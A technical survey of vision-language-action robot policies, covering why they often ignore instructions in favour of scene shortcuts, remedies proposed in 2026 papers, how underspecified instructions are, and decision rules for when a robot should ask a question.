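DeepMind's MIA, from 2021, shows how far imitation could go before large pretrained backbones became standard. It had 57 million parameters, about a ninetieth of π0.7's total, and learned language entirely from the Playhouse recordings. In the design described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, an image of 96 by 72 pixels became 432 vectors, which a small transformer combined with the words of the instruction. The result passed through a memory network to the action heads, most of which chose among bins. MIA produced eight sets of movements per observation, 3.75 times a second. It chose the parts of each action in order, so the sideways movement of its gaze influenced the vertical one. This made it less likely to combine parts of different plausible actions.

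Besides behaviour cloning, MIA was trained to tell matching pairs of image and instruction from mismatched ones, which were made by shuffling the instructions in a batch of recordings. MIA did worse without this extra task. It also did worse when it chose movements one at a time instead of eight at a time. DeepMind's team wasn't sure why. One guess was that choosing one at a time means learning from images so close together that they are nearly identical but may call for different actions, which is confusing.

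The abstract reports that MIA has a 75% success rate with cooperative people. In the results section, however, the success rate is over 70%, and 75% is MIA's rate relative to that of people in the same role, so the true success rate is probably a little below 75%. The team also compared versions of the network from different points in training. The version with the lowest loss on held-out recordings always did worse with people than one trained for longer, even though the latter had begun to overfit.

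MIA couldn't act on words missing from its recordings. It needed just under 12 hours of new recordings to learn to handle a drum, and about one hour to learn what it means to "clear" a table. A pretrained backbone removes much of this work because it already contains the concept of a drum. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's newest vision-language-action model in July. The model controls an entire humanoid, including hands with 22 joint movements each, while a separate model plans the steps and handles conversation with people. A smaller version of the system can adapt to a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

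### Current designs

π0.5, from April 2025, splits the decision in two. Given a request $\ell$ such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a smaller instruction $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses movements for that:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell)$$

The same network chooses the next subtask and produces the movements, which depend on the original request only through that subtask. This lets the model use much more varied training data. Web images and people's spoken advice can help it choose subtasks, while recordings from other robots teach it to move. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots doing housework, and in the first training stage 97.6% of the examples came from other sources. Black and colleagues nevertheless had it clean kitchens and bedrooms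 in homes that weren't in the training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Writing out intermediate steps may not help on every kind of task. When Lin and colleagues had their policies write descriptions before acting, success in their simulated tests didn't improve.

GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, consists of two networks with three billion parameters in total. A two-billion-parameter vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a 32-layer diffusion transformer turns its output and the robot's joint positions into movements. NVIDIA trained the model on 20,854 hours of recordings of people working, made with first-person cameras, wrist cameras and hand-tracking sensors. Increasing this data from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion.

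*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two world-action models. LingBot-VA predicts upcoming video frames and movements together, processing both in a shared internal format. FastWAM, like GR-1, predicts video only during training, which saves time when it runs. Predicting video doesn't ensure that a policy follows instructions, since both models usually went for the familiar object when the instruction named a different one. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 did the same.

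NVIDIA has since moved to this design. GR00T 2, announced on November 9, 2026, uses one diffusion transformer to predict both future images and movements. Ordinary video has no motor commands to copy, but it shows what happens next, so a network that predicts images can learn from it. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) reports that the model was trained on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots. With more human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

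The model still benefits greatly from demonstrations of the task at hand. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that on 50 tasks new to the robot, the model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task, and 95% with five. The paper also reports that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration, a much easier standard than completing them reliably. Other companies are making this kind of adaptation a product. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own recordings, train the company's latest models on them, and run the resulting models on their robots.

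General-purpose models can now also control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee connecting GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asking it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The painting was very good after five iterations. Astra also scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a robotics benchmark, but 易 reports that it took 18.56 seconds per response. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds, so it is far better suited to catching a slipping cup.

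## Why a policy can imitate well and ignore the instruction

Behaviour cloning scores a policy on how well it predicts the operator's movements, regardless of which inputs it uses. If a drawer appears in the recordings only with the instruction "open the drawer", a policy can learn to open it on sight and never use the words. Such a policy has learned a *scene shortcut*, meaning it infers the task from what is visible. The shortcut works as long as people ask for what the recordings showed. Ordinary tests rarely expose it because they repeat the training tasks.

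### How much the instruction can add

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the shortcut with a short piece of information theory. Let $v$ be what the cameras show. The conditional entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known:

$$H(\ell \mid v) = -\,\mathbb{E}_v \sum_\ell p(\ell \mid v)\,\log_2 p(\ell \mid v)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when the operator's actions $a$ are known too:

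$$H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) = I(\ell; a \mid v)$$

Entropy is never negative, which gives the bound $I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number measures how much the instruction helps to predict the actions. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is close to zero and the instruction can barely improve that prediction.

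Suppose that 95% of the recordings at one table show "put the cup near the plate" and the other 5% show "put the plate on the shelf". Then

$$H(\ell \mid v) = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

A policy that successfully moves the cup every time satisfies 95% of requests drawn in the same proportions. If the two tasks are equally common, the bound rises to 1 bit and the same policy satisfies 50%.

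The bound also limits how much training can gain from language. If $a$ stands for all the actions in a recording, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a higher average loss than the best policy that uses it, and the difference is exactly $I(\ell; a \mid v)$. At the table with the 95% task, that is at most 0.29 bits for the whole recording. Even with two equally common tasks, 1 bit spread over the 1,500 training examples in a 30-second recording comes to less than 0.001 bits per example. (This assumes that the policy can see what has happened so far. Once the arm is heading for the cup, the images show which task it is.)

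Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevent a model from learning any link between words and actions beyond what the scene already provides, which seems too strong. The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction with little increase in loss on the recordings, but not that training will produce such a policy. Two policies with the same loss can behave differently when someone standing at the drawer asks for something else. A pretrained backbone also already connects many words to objects.

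### Taking the instruction away

Most experiments on this question use LIBERO, a benchmark that simulates a single robot arm with one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each, and every task has an instruction and an automatic test of success. The Spatial suite varies where objects are placed, Object varies what the robot handles, and Long contains tasks with several stages. In Goal, the scene stays the same and only the task changes.

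Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on all four suites. It did nearly as well as the normal version on three of them but scored only 9.8% on Goal, about what a policy would get by attempting the same one of the ten tasks regardless of the request. If the tasks in Goal are equally common, the bound there is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

This experiment shows that a policy can complete most of LIBERO from the scene alone, but a policy trained with instructions might still use them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instruction from three normally trained policies only during the test. The table gives success rates in per cent.

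| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' baseline, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Same design, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed for the test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, instruction removed for the test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, instruction removed for the test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

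With instructions, all three of these policies average more than 94% success. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often except on Goal, while the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell by more than half. That drop is only weak evidence that π0 understood the instructions, because unfamiliar input such as an empty instruction can disrupt a policy for other reasons.

The shortcut is less useful where the data are more varied. On recordings from BridgeData V2 and RT-1, Lian and colleagues' policy had an imitation loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SIMPLER, a simulator that looks different from the training images, the version with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials, and the version without them almost never did.

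### Naming a different object

Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct test in October 2026 on the Object suite, which has ten scenes with six objects each. They kept the starting positions of the robot and the objects the same and changed only the target named in the instruction. For example, "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible, within reach and present in the training data. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They then repeated the test with the vision-language-action models on a real robot in six scenes.

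| Setting and policy | Went for the old target (%) | Went for the new target (%) | Completed the task with the new target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 86.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 98.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 80.8 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

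A policy that chose among the six objects at random would go for the named one about 17% of the time, so all four did worse than chance. They also handled the old target competently. On the real robot, GR00T N1.7 completed the task with the old target in 90.8% of trials. In these *wrong-object failures*, the robot performs the instructed action on an object that the instruction did not name. They look like successes to anyone who doesn't check the instruction, and a learned judge that also ignores the instruction would reward them.

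Policies seem to reach for the object they learned to handle in a scene, even when the instruction names a different one. Fang and colleagues wrote new instructions for LIBERO scenes and tested three policies, which touched the requested object in 39.0% of trials and completed 20.0% of the tasks. When the researchers removed the familiar object from each scene, these rates rose to 64.4% and 40.0%. The policies could therefore do more of the tasks than they had completed in the first test.

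Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MANIPSCOPE*, confirmed the pattern with more policies and a stricter test. They took twelve policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and ran them in new scenes that needed similar skills. In eleven scenes where the robot had to choose among objects, it moved an object other than the target in 84.6% of the failed episodes. The researchers then replayed each starting state once per candidate object, naming a different object each time. A policy that always prefers the same object can never follow all of these instructions, and one that chooses at random would follow them all in 16% of the states. Ten of the policies did so in 3.9% of the states, while an agent based on GPT-6 did so in 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

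Each RoboTwin task with coloured blocks has a single goal, which its instructions phrase in different ways, so a policy can fit the training data without using the words to choose among blocks. Two of the twelve policies still followed instructions about colour after training on this data. This supports the weaker reading of the information bound, in which the data make the shortcut easy to learn and other parts of the training determine whether a policy adopts it.

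*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to driving. The researchers asked a simulated car to turn left in one run and to go straight in another, from the same starting point, and counted how often a system completed both. Across six systems, 93.2% of the successful runs were paired with a failure on the other request, and the best system completed 1.04% of the pairs. The 93.2% partly reflects how seldom these systems completed anything. If a system completes 8% of requests at random, about 92% of its successes will be paired with a failure even if it has no favourite manoeuvre. The results for a system called LMDrive point more clearly to a fixed preference, because it completed 14 requests in all three wordings tried but never completed the opposite request. Ordinary driving scores did not reflect these failures. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, another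 system, Alpamayo 1.5, had a perfect safety record and a driving score of 97 out of 100, but it completed none of the 30 pairs.

### The words have an effect, but not the right one

Despite these failures, the instruction still has some influence. Jiang and colleagues also used templates and word lists to replace whole instructions with random sentences about things such as rusty umbrellas. On the Object suite, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and LingBot-VA's from 99.6% to 49.2%. On the Goal suite, the success rates of all four policies fell from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%.

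Smaller changes to the instruction often made little difference. When the researchers replaced only the object names with random nouns on the Spatial suite, π0.5 still succeeded 99.0% of the time, although FastWAM fell from 98.2% to 73.6%. A random sentence may lower success because it is unlike anything in training, so a drop shows that the words affect the robot's movements but not that the robot does what they ask.

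The Goal suite provides better evidence that a policy uses the instruction, because a policy can't reach 97% there without using it to choose among the ten tasks. But the policy may treat each familiar sentence as a label for a familiar task. Xu and colleagues, who introduced the action pretraining method *APT*, tested this with LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the benchmark. When the instruction for a Goal scene named a different object, π0.5 never succeeded.

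Jiang and colleagues then looked for the new target inside the networks by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the named object from each network's internal representation of the instruction. The probe was almost always right for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after training on the test tasks. So the policies represented "milk" internally while reaching for the ketchup. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the probe worked on the part of the network that processes the instruction's own words, but it does rule out that training had erased the word.

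Other measurements suggest that the instruction has too little effect on the movements. By an attention-based measure, it accounted for 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action expert on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. In one example, the researchers changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the new words stayed on the tomato sauce. After training on the test tasks, the internal representation of the instruction depended more on the scene and less on the named object. Jiang and colleagues note that none of this establishes the cause of the failure.

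A conflicting image can even make a policy move opposite to the instruction. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a small policy on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. With the matching image, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. Without an image, the rate was 63%. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it fell to 35%, below the 50% expected by chance.

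### What to do and how to do it

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish *what-level* instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from *how-level* instructions, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". A policy could choose the right carrot and the right plate every time and still ignore instructions about how to grasp the carrot.

Park and colleagues tested five policies in SIMPLER, including LangForce and another one designed to follow instructions better. They had a vision-language model watch each failed attempt and write a correction of one or two sentences. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections fitted what had gone wrong. The researchers then repeated each attempt from the same starting state with the correction, with an inverted version that gave the opposite advice, and with no added text but a different random seed.

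When the three general-purpose policies retried failed attempts, they succeeded 12.8% of the time with the correction, 11.8% with the opposite advice, and 28.2% with no advice. Comparing the corrections with the no-advice retries is a little unfair, because the corrected attempts kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The similar results for correct and opposite advice are harder to dismiss, and no policy showed a statistically significant benefit from the correct advice.

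Continual advice during the task made the policies less successful. A separate model watched the robot and described the next step at regular intervals. Average success fell from 69.4% to 56.5% for the general-purpose policies, and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the two designed to follow instructions. Some of the advice may have been wrong, but Park and colleagues suspect that the training data are mainly responsible. Because the instruction stays the same throughout a recording, the policy can use it to identify the task but gets no practice in changing its movements when the words change.

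To test this explanation, the researchers kept the recordings and wrote new instructions for each part. They used a language model to turn existing annotations of the direction of movement at each moment into 272,662 instructions for 43,771 recordings. After training on these instructions, the five policies moved in the direction given by a correction about 84% of the time, compared with about 53% after the same amount of training on the original instructions. Chance is 50%.

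The improvement was narrow. Task success didn't rise consistently, and the policies did no better when the instruction specified which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. They also failed to go around a transparent barrier that only the instruction mentioned, passing over it in every successful attempt. The new training instructions were mostly about directions such as left and up, and rarely mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach from. The policies seem to have learned to follow only the kinds of advice they practised.

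### Remedies in training

According to the information bound, the most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the policy can't infer the instruction from the image alone. Fang and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. They then tested it ten times on each of four alternative tasks. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two of each. The extra demonstrations also taught the robot the movements, so not all of the gain comes from better use of language.

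Recording new demonstrations is expensive. Counterfactual instruction labels reuse existing demonstrations by adding other instructions that would have made sense in the same scene, along with the movements that would have satisfied them. The new movements are essential because if someone changes "ketchup" to "milk" and leaves the recording unchanged, the policy learns to pick up the ketchup when asked for milk. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Catherine Glossop and others that applies this method to robot navigation, where an alternative route is probably easier to generate than an alternative grasp.

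LangForce changes the training objective instead. It aims to increase the ratio between the probability of an action with the instruction and its probability without it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)} = \log \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

The right-hand side is large when the action makes the instruction much easier to guess than the scene alone does. It is zero in a scene where the operator always opens the drawer. Its average over the recordings is the mutual information $I(\ell; a \mid v)$, so the objective can only push the policy to use a connection between instruction and action that the recordings already contain.

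An additional 64 tokens carry information from the backbone to the part of the network that produces actions. Lian and colleagues train LangForce with these tokens in two positions. When placed before the instruction, the tokens contain information only from the images. When placed after it, they contain information from both the images and the instruction. An extra term in the loss rewards the backbone for predicting the instruction from the images and the tokens that precede it. It is unclear from the formula why this should strengthen the link between words and actions, because those tokens only contain information that is already in the images. The term may help mainly by preserving the backbone's language ability. After robot training, the baseline responded to a maths problem with gibberish, while the LangForce version solved it.

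Whatever the reason, success in SIMPLER rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, although the paper's text elsewhere gives 63.5% for the same method. On a real table with four kinds of vegetable, where the robot needed the instruction to know which one to pick up, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. Xu and colleagues found a drawback when they ran LangForce on LIBERO-PRO. When the instruction named a new target in Spatial scenes, LangForce succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 1% for π0.5. But when the instruction stayed the same and the objects in Goal scenes changed places, LangForce succeeded in 4% and π0.5 in 38%. They suggest that the method makes the policy depend too much on words and too little on what it sees.

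Action pretraining, the method in *APT*, seems to take the opposite approach. It withholds the instructions until the action expert has learned to produce plausible movements. The instructions are then needed only to select among those movements. Averaged over new targets and changed positions in LIBERO-PRO, the best version succeeded in 27% of trials, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. On a real robot, it picked and placed unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for π0.5. However, 27% is still far below what the same kinds of policy score on the original LIBERO.

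*LA4VLA* instead removes the images and first trains the policy on 33,000 short movements with written descriptions. Combined with ordinary pretraining, this raised success on real tasks by 45 percentage points over no pretraining, to 83.3%. This result does not measure whether the policy obeys a changed instruction. Since leaving out the words helped in one project and leaving out the images helped in the other, part of the benefit may come from training the network on movements before it has to combine them with both images and words.

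Fang and colleagues' remedy can work without any further training. The robot's computer predicts one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{with}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{without}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the familiar cup is on the left, at $-1$, and the requested cup is on the right, at $+1$. If the policy predicts $-1$ without the instruction and $-0.2$ with it, then $\omega = 1.5$ gives $0.2$, which is on the correct side but well short of the cup, and $\omega = 3$ gives $1.4$, which overshoots. In the experiments, stronger guidance likewise made the policy less likely to default to the familiar task but eventually made its movements less accurate. With $\omega = 1.5$ and a separate model trained to predict without the instruction, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of trials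 with new instructions, up from 30.8%, and completed 21.7% of the tasks, up from 13.2%. The method also helped when combined with extra demonstrations, raising successes from 22 to 30 out of 40 on the four real-robot tasks with two demonstrations of each alternative.

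## What an instruction leaves open

Even a policy that used every word of "put the cup near the plate" would have to make decisions that the words don't settle. If a blue cup and a red cup stand on the table, the instruction has at least five gaps:

| What is open | In this scene | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which object | The blue cup or the red cup | Ambiguity |
| How far "near" reaches | Somewhere between touching the plate and the far side of the table | Vagueness |
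| The manner of acting | Lifting the cup or dragging it, holding the handle or the rim | Omission |
| Side conditions | Not spilling anything, not knocking over the other cup | Omission |
| When the task is finished | When the cup touches the table, or when the gripper has let go and moved away | Omission |

An instruction is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct readings. For example, "the cup" could mean the blue cup or the red one. A word is *vague* if it has no sharp boundary. A cup 2 cm from the plate is near it and a cup 80 cm away is not, but there is no exact distance at which "near" stops applying. An *omission* is a requirement that the speaker doesn't mention, often because a human listener wouldn't need to hear it.

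*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists "what is 'near'?" as one of the ambiguities of language that a reward must cope with. Strictly speaking, "near" is vague rather than ambiguous, and the difference matters in practice. The answer "the red one" removes an ambiguity completely, while "a bit closer" only narrows the meaning of a vague word. Instructions also omit requirements, and nobody can list every requirement they have left out.

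Whether an instruction is ambiguous also depends on the scene. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a robot should act, ask or refuse. Derner counts an instruction as ambiguous if it has several admissible readings that lead to different actions. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. Derner excludes choices between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would pick one. By that standard, "the cup" isn't ambiguous when the scene contains two identical cups.

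### How people phrase a task

*The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, October 2026) measured how much people leave out of instructions. Fifty students with no experience of robotics watched videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or packing food by colour. For each video, they worked out what the robot's user wanted and wrote how they would ask another person for the same thing. They saw no task names or sample wordings, and wrote 750 instructions in total. The researchers specified a human listener because people may become unnaturally literal when they address a robot. Someone used to a particular robot might therefore be more explicit than these students were.

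The researchers broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. They then labelled each of these components as omitted, mentioned in a way that requires looking at the scene, or stated directly. Two language models proposed the labels, and two people had to agree on each one. The labels give three scores:

- *Coverage* is the share of components that the instruction mentions at all.
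- *Groundedness* is the share that it states directly.
- *Decomposition* is the number of manipulations it describes separately, divided by the number of events.

"Put both cups near the plate" describes two events with six components. It mentions all six, so its coverage is 1. The listener has to look at the table to find the two cups, so its groundedness is 4/6. The sentence describes both movements at once, so its decomposition is 1/2.

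| Events in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

As tasks grew longer, people added a few words but left much more for the listener to work out, mainly when the task had a pattern they could name. They listed events one by one in 63% of instructions when the events had little in common, but in only 12% when a single rule covered them, such as putting all the black items in a bin. For tasks with an obvious purpose, such as tidying up toys, people gave a purpose or preference instead of an action or a result in 55% of instructions.

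These scores probably understate how much people leave open, because they cover only actions, objects and destinations. "Put the red cup near the plate" would score 1 on all three, although it doesn't specify how near, how to hold the cup or what to avoid on the way.

### What policies fail to recover

Xu and Wu then tested three policies on 120 simulated tasks from RoboLab. A language model wrote the instructions in the same forms that people had used. (In a blind comparison, people identified the human-written version 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.) These are the results for π0.5, the best of the three, when the instruction described each event separately:

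| Form of the instruction | Example | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explicit | "Put the banana in the bowl" | 38.0 |
| Object or destination identifiable from the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2 |
| Result instead of action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5 |
| Object or destination left out | "Put the banana away" | 26.9 |
| Purpose instead of action | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8 |

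The policy performed only slightly worse when the scene supplied the missing detail, but much worse when it had to infer the goal. It also had trouble dividing a request into steps. On tasks with several events, it succeeded 23.5% of the time with fully explicit instructions, 15.9% when the instruction grouped objects together ("the mug and the bowl") and 13.1% when it described them as a set ("all the yellow objects"). Across the three policies, each step that the instruction didn't spell out lowered the success rate by 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 for a detail that the policy could find by looking. In long tasks, people tend to leave out steps, which are what the policies are worst at recovering.

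Long tasks can be difficult even when no information is missing. π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that outputs discrete action tokens, succeeded 8.2% of the time when given all the explicit commands at once and 19.5% when given them one at a time.

The successes are also hard to interpret. Some instructions stated a purpose but, by the study's coding, no action, object or destination. π0.5 still succeeded with 18.8% of them, half its rate with fully explicit instructions. It may have inferred the task from the purpose, or it may have done the obvious thing in the scene regardless of the wording, like the policies that take scene shortcuts. The results fit both explanations because the experiment varied the wording but not the task.

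### A grasp that suits the purpose

How to carry out an instruction often depends on a purpose that the speaker mentions only in passing. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 500 simulated scenes with requests such as "pick up the hot pan" and "pick up the mug to give to someone". To succeed, a policy had to lift the object by a suitable part, such as the pan's handle. The researchers had labeled the possible grasps on each object as suitable or unsuitable. After a lift, a program found the five labeled grasps nearest to the point between the robot's fingertips and counted a success if at least three were suitable.

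The best policy, a world-action model called DreamZero, succeeded in 26.6% of the scenes, and π0.5 in 19.4%. The rates were nearly twice as high when any successful lift counted, so close to half of the lifts used the wrong part of the object.

A more explicit request, "pick up the pan by the handle", made little difference, and neither did removing the purpose. So the unstated requirement can't be the whole problem. The policies may not connect "handle" with the right part of the pan, or handles may be harder for them to grip. Guru and colleagues suspect the training data, because all of the policies had trained on DROID, whose instructions almost never mention where to grasp an object. Park and colleagues' policies likewise failed to grasp a carrot by the end that the instruction named.

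The test also shows how hard it is to decide for someone else what an instruction leaves open. The researchers say a robot handing over a mug should hold it by the handle, to avoid touching the part the other person will drink from. Many people would instead offer the other person the handle, especially if the mug is hot.

### Three people's idea of "near"

For a vague word, there may be no single correct boundary to recover. Suppose three people share a kitchen, and they accept a cup as "near the plate" up to 5, 10 and 20 cm away. A cup at 12 cm satisfies only one of them. The average approval of a placement at distance $d$ is

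$$A(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le 5 \text{ cm} \\ 2/3 & \text{if } 5 < d \le 10 \text{ cm} \\ 1/3 & \text{if } 10 < d \le 20 \text{ cm} \\ 0 & \text{if } d > 20 \text{ cm.} \end{cases}$$

A policy that maximises average approval always places the cup within 5 cm of the plate. Approval is the same at every distance in that range, so the policy might push the cup right up against the plate every time.

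Imitation gives a different result. Suppose each person records the same number of demonstrations and spreads the placements evenly between 0 cm and their own limit. A policy that copies them perfectly puts 58% of cups within 5 cm, 25% between 5 and 10 cm, and 17% between 10 and 20 cm. Its average approval is 81%. (Real demonstrations may not reveal anyone's limit, because a person who would accept 20 cm may still always put the cup at 3 cm.)

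If the robot doesn't know who is speaking and a close placement does no harm, maximising approval is clearly better, because it satisfies everyone. Imitation is better when the demonstrations contain information that the approval score leaves out. For example, people may leave more room when the plate holds hot soup, and a judgement of whether the cup is "near" would not reflect that. Imitation is also safer if the approval comes from a model that may misjudge unusual placements, and it is the natural choice if the policy is meant to simulate a varied group of people.

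Maximising approval works so well in this example because the three ranges overlap. Suppose instead that one person wants the cup within 5 cm, while the other two want it between 8 and 20 cm away to leave room for a fork. The highest possible average approval is then 67%, and a policy that reaches it never satisfies the first person. Imitation would satisfy that person a third of the time but lower average approval to 56%. A robot that knew what the speaker wanted could satisfy all three.

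### Working out what the speaker meant

Listeners fill many gaps from context. Suppose the blue cup is already beside the plate and the red one is at the edge of the table. "Put the cup near the plate" almost certainly refers to the red cup, because someone who meant the blue one would have had no reason to speak. Bayes' rule expresses this reasoning:

$$P(g \mid \ell, c) \propto P(\ell \mid g, c)\; P(g \mid c)$$

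Here $g$ is the speaker's goal, $\ell$ the instruction and $c$ the context. Suppose both cups are equally likely targets before the speaker gives the instruction. If people would say this sentence 50% of the time when they want the red cup moved and 2% of the time when they want the blue one moved, the probability that the speaker wants the red cup moved is $0.50/0.52$, or about 96%.

The difficult part is estimating how likely a person with a given goal is to use particular words. Many systems now use a language model for this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to propose several possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation so far. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model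 to connect a remark such as "I'm thirsty" with the cups or drinks in an unfamiliar room.

A person's actions are also evidence of what they want. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot helping a cook who states a couple of preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and then starts on one of 30 recipes. The robot doesn't have the recipe list. Over 967 trials, a robot that combined the cook's words and actions caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal, compared with 11.8 for one that used only the actions. A robot that let a language model choose each step from the stated preferences caused 11.4 or 13.1, depending on the model.

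The combined method named the right dish 57.5% of the time, not much better than the alternatives, which did so 45% to 57% of the time. But the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, and that was apparently enough to fetch useful ingredients.

Inferring what an instruction leaves open is risky when a system is too sure of its guess. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they can interpret vague commands.

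### When a question is worth its cost

The robot can also ask questions, such as "Do you want red or white sauce?" When Ghose and colleagues allowed this, unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 to either 4.1 or 3.1, depending on the language model, and the robot named the right dish 75% or 79% of the time. It asked roughly two questions per meal.

Each question takes up someone's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. Let $R(a, g)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when the speaker's goal is $g$, let $y$ be the answer to the question, and let $k$ be the cost of asking. The robot should ask if

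$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,g) \mid y\big]\Big] - k \;>\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,g)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the robot's expected value if it hears the answer before acting, minus the penalty for asking. The right-hand side is its highest expected value if it acts now.

When the robot must choose between two cups and can rely on the answer to its question, it should ask if $(1-p)L > k$, where $p$ is the probability that its best guess is right, $L$ is the penalty for moving the wrong cup, and $k$ is the penalty for asking. If moving the wrong cup is five times as bad as asking, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure.

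Derner sets slightly different penalties: 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking an unnecessary question and 0 for asking a necessary one. If $p$ is now the probability that the instruction is clear, and ambiguity is the only doubt, the average penalty is $5(1-p)$ for acting and $p$ for asking, so the robot should act only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83%.

Real answers are not always reliable. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for this in a related problem, where a robot has failed at a task and must decide whether to trust its own diagnosis or ask a person. Its example assigns a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 11 in total to a wrong one, and 3 to a question. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The robot should then act alone if its diagnosis is right more than 59% of the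 time. This threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1, and falls to 24% if it is 6. If it is 10, the robot should never ask.

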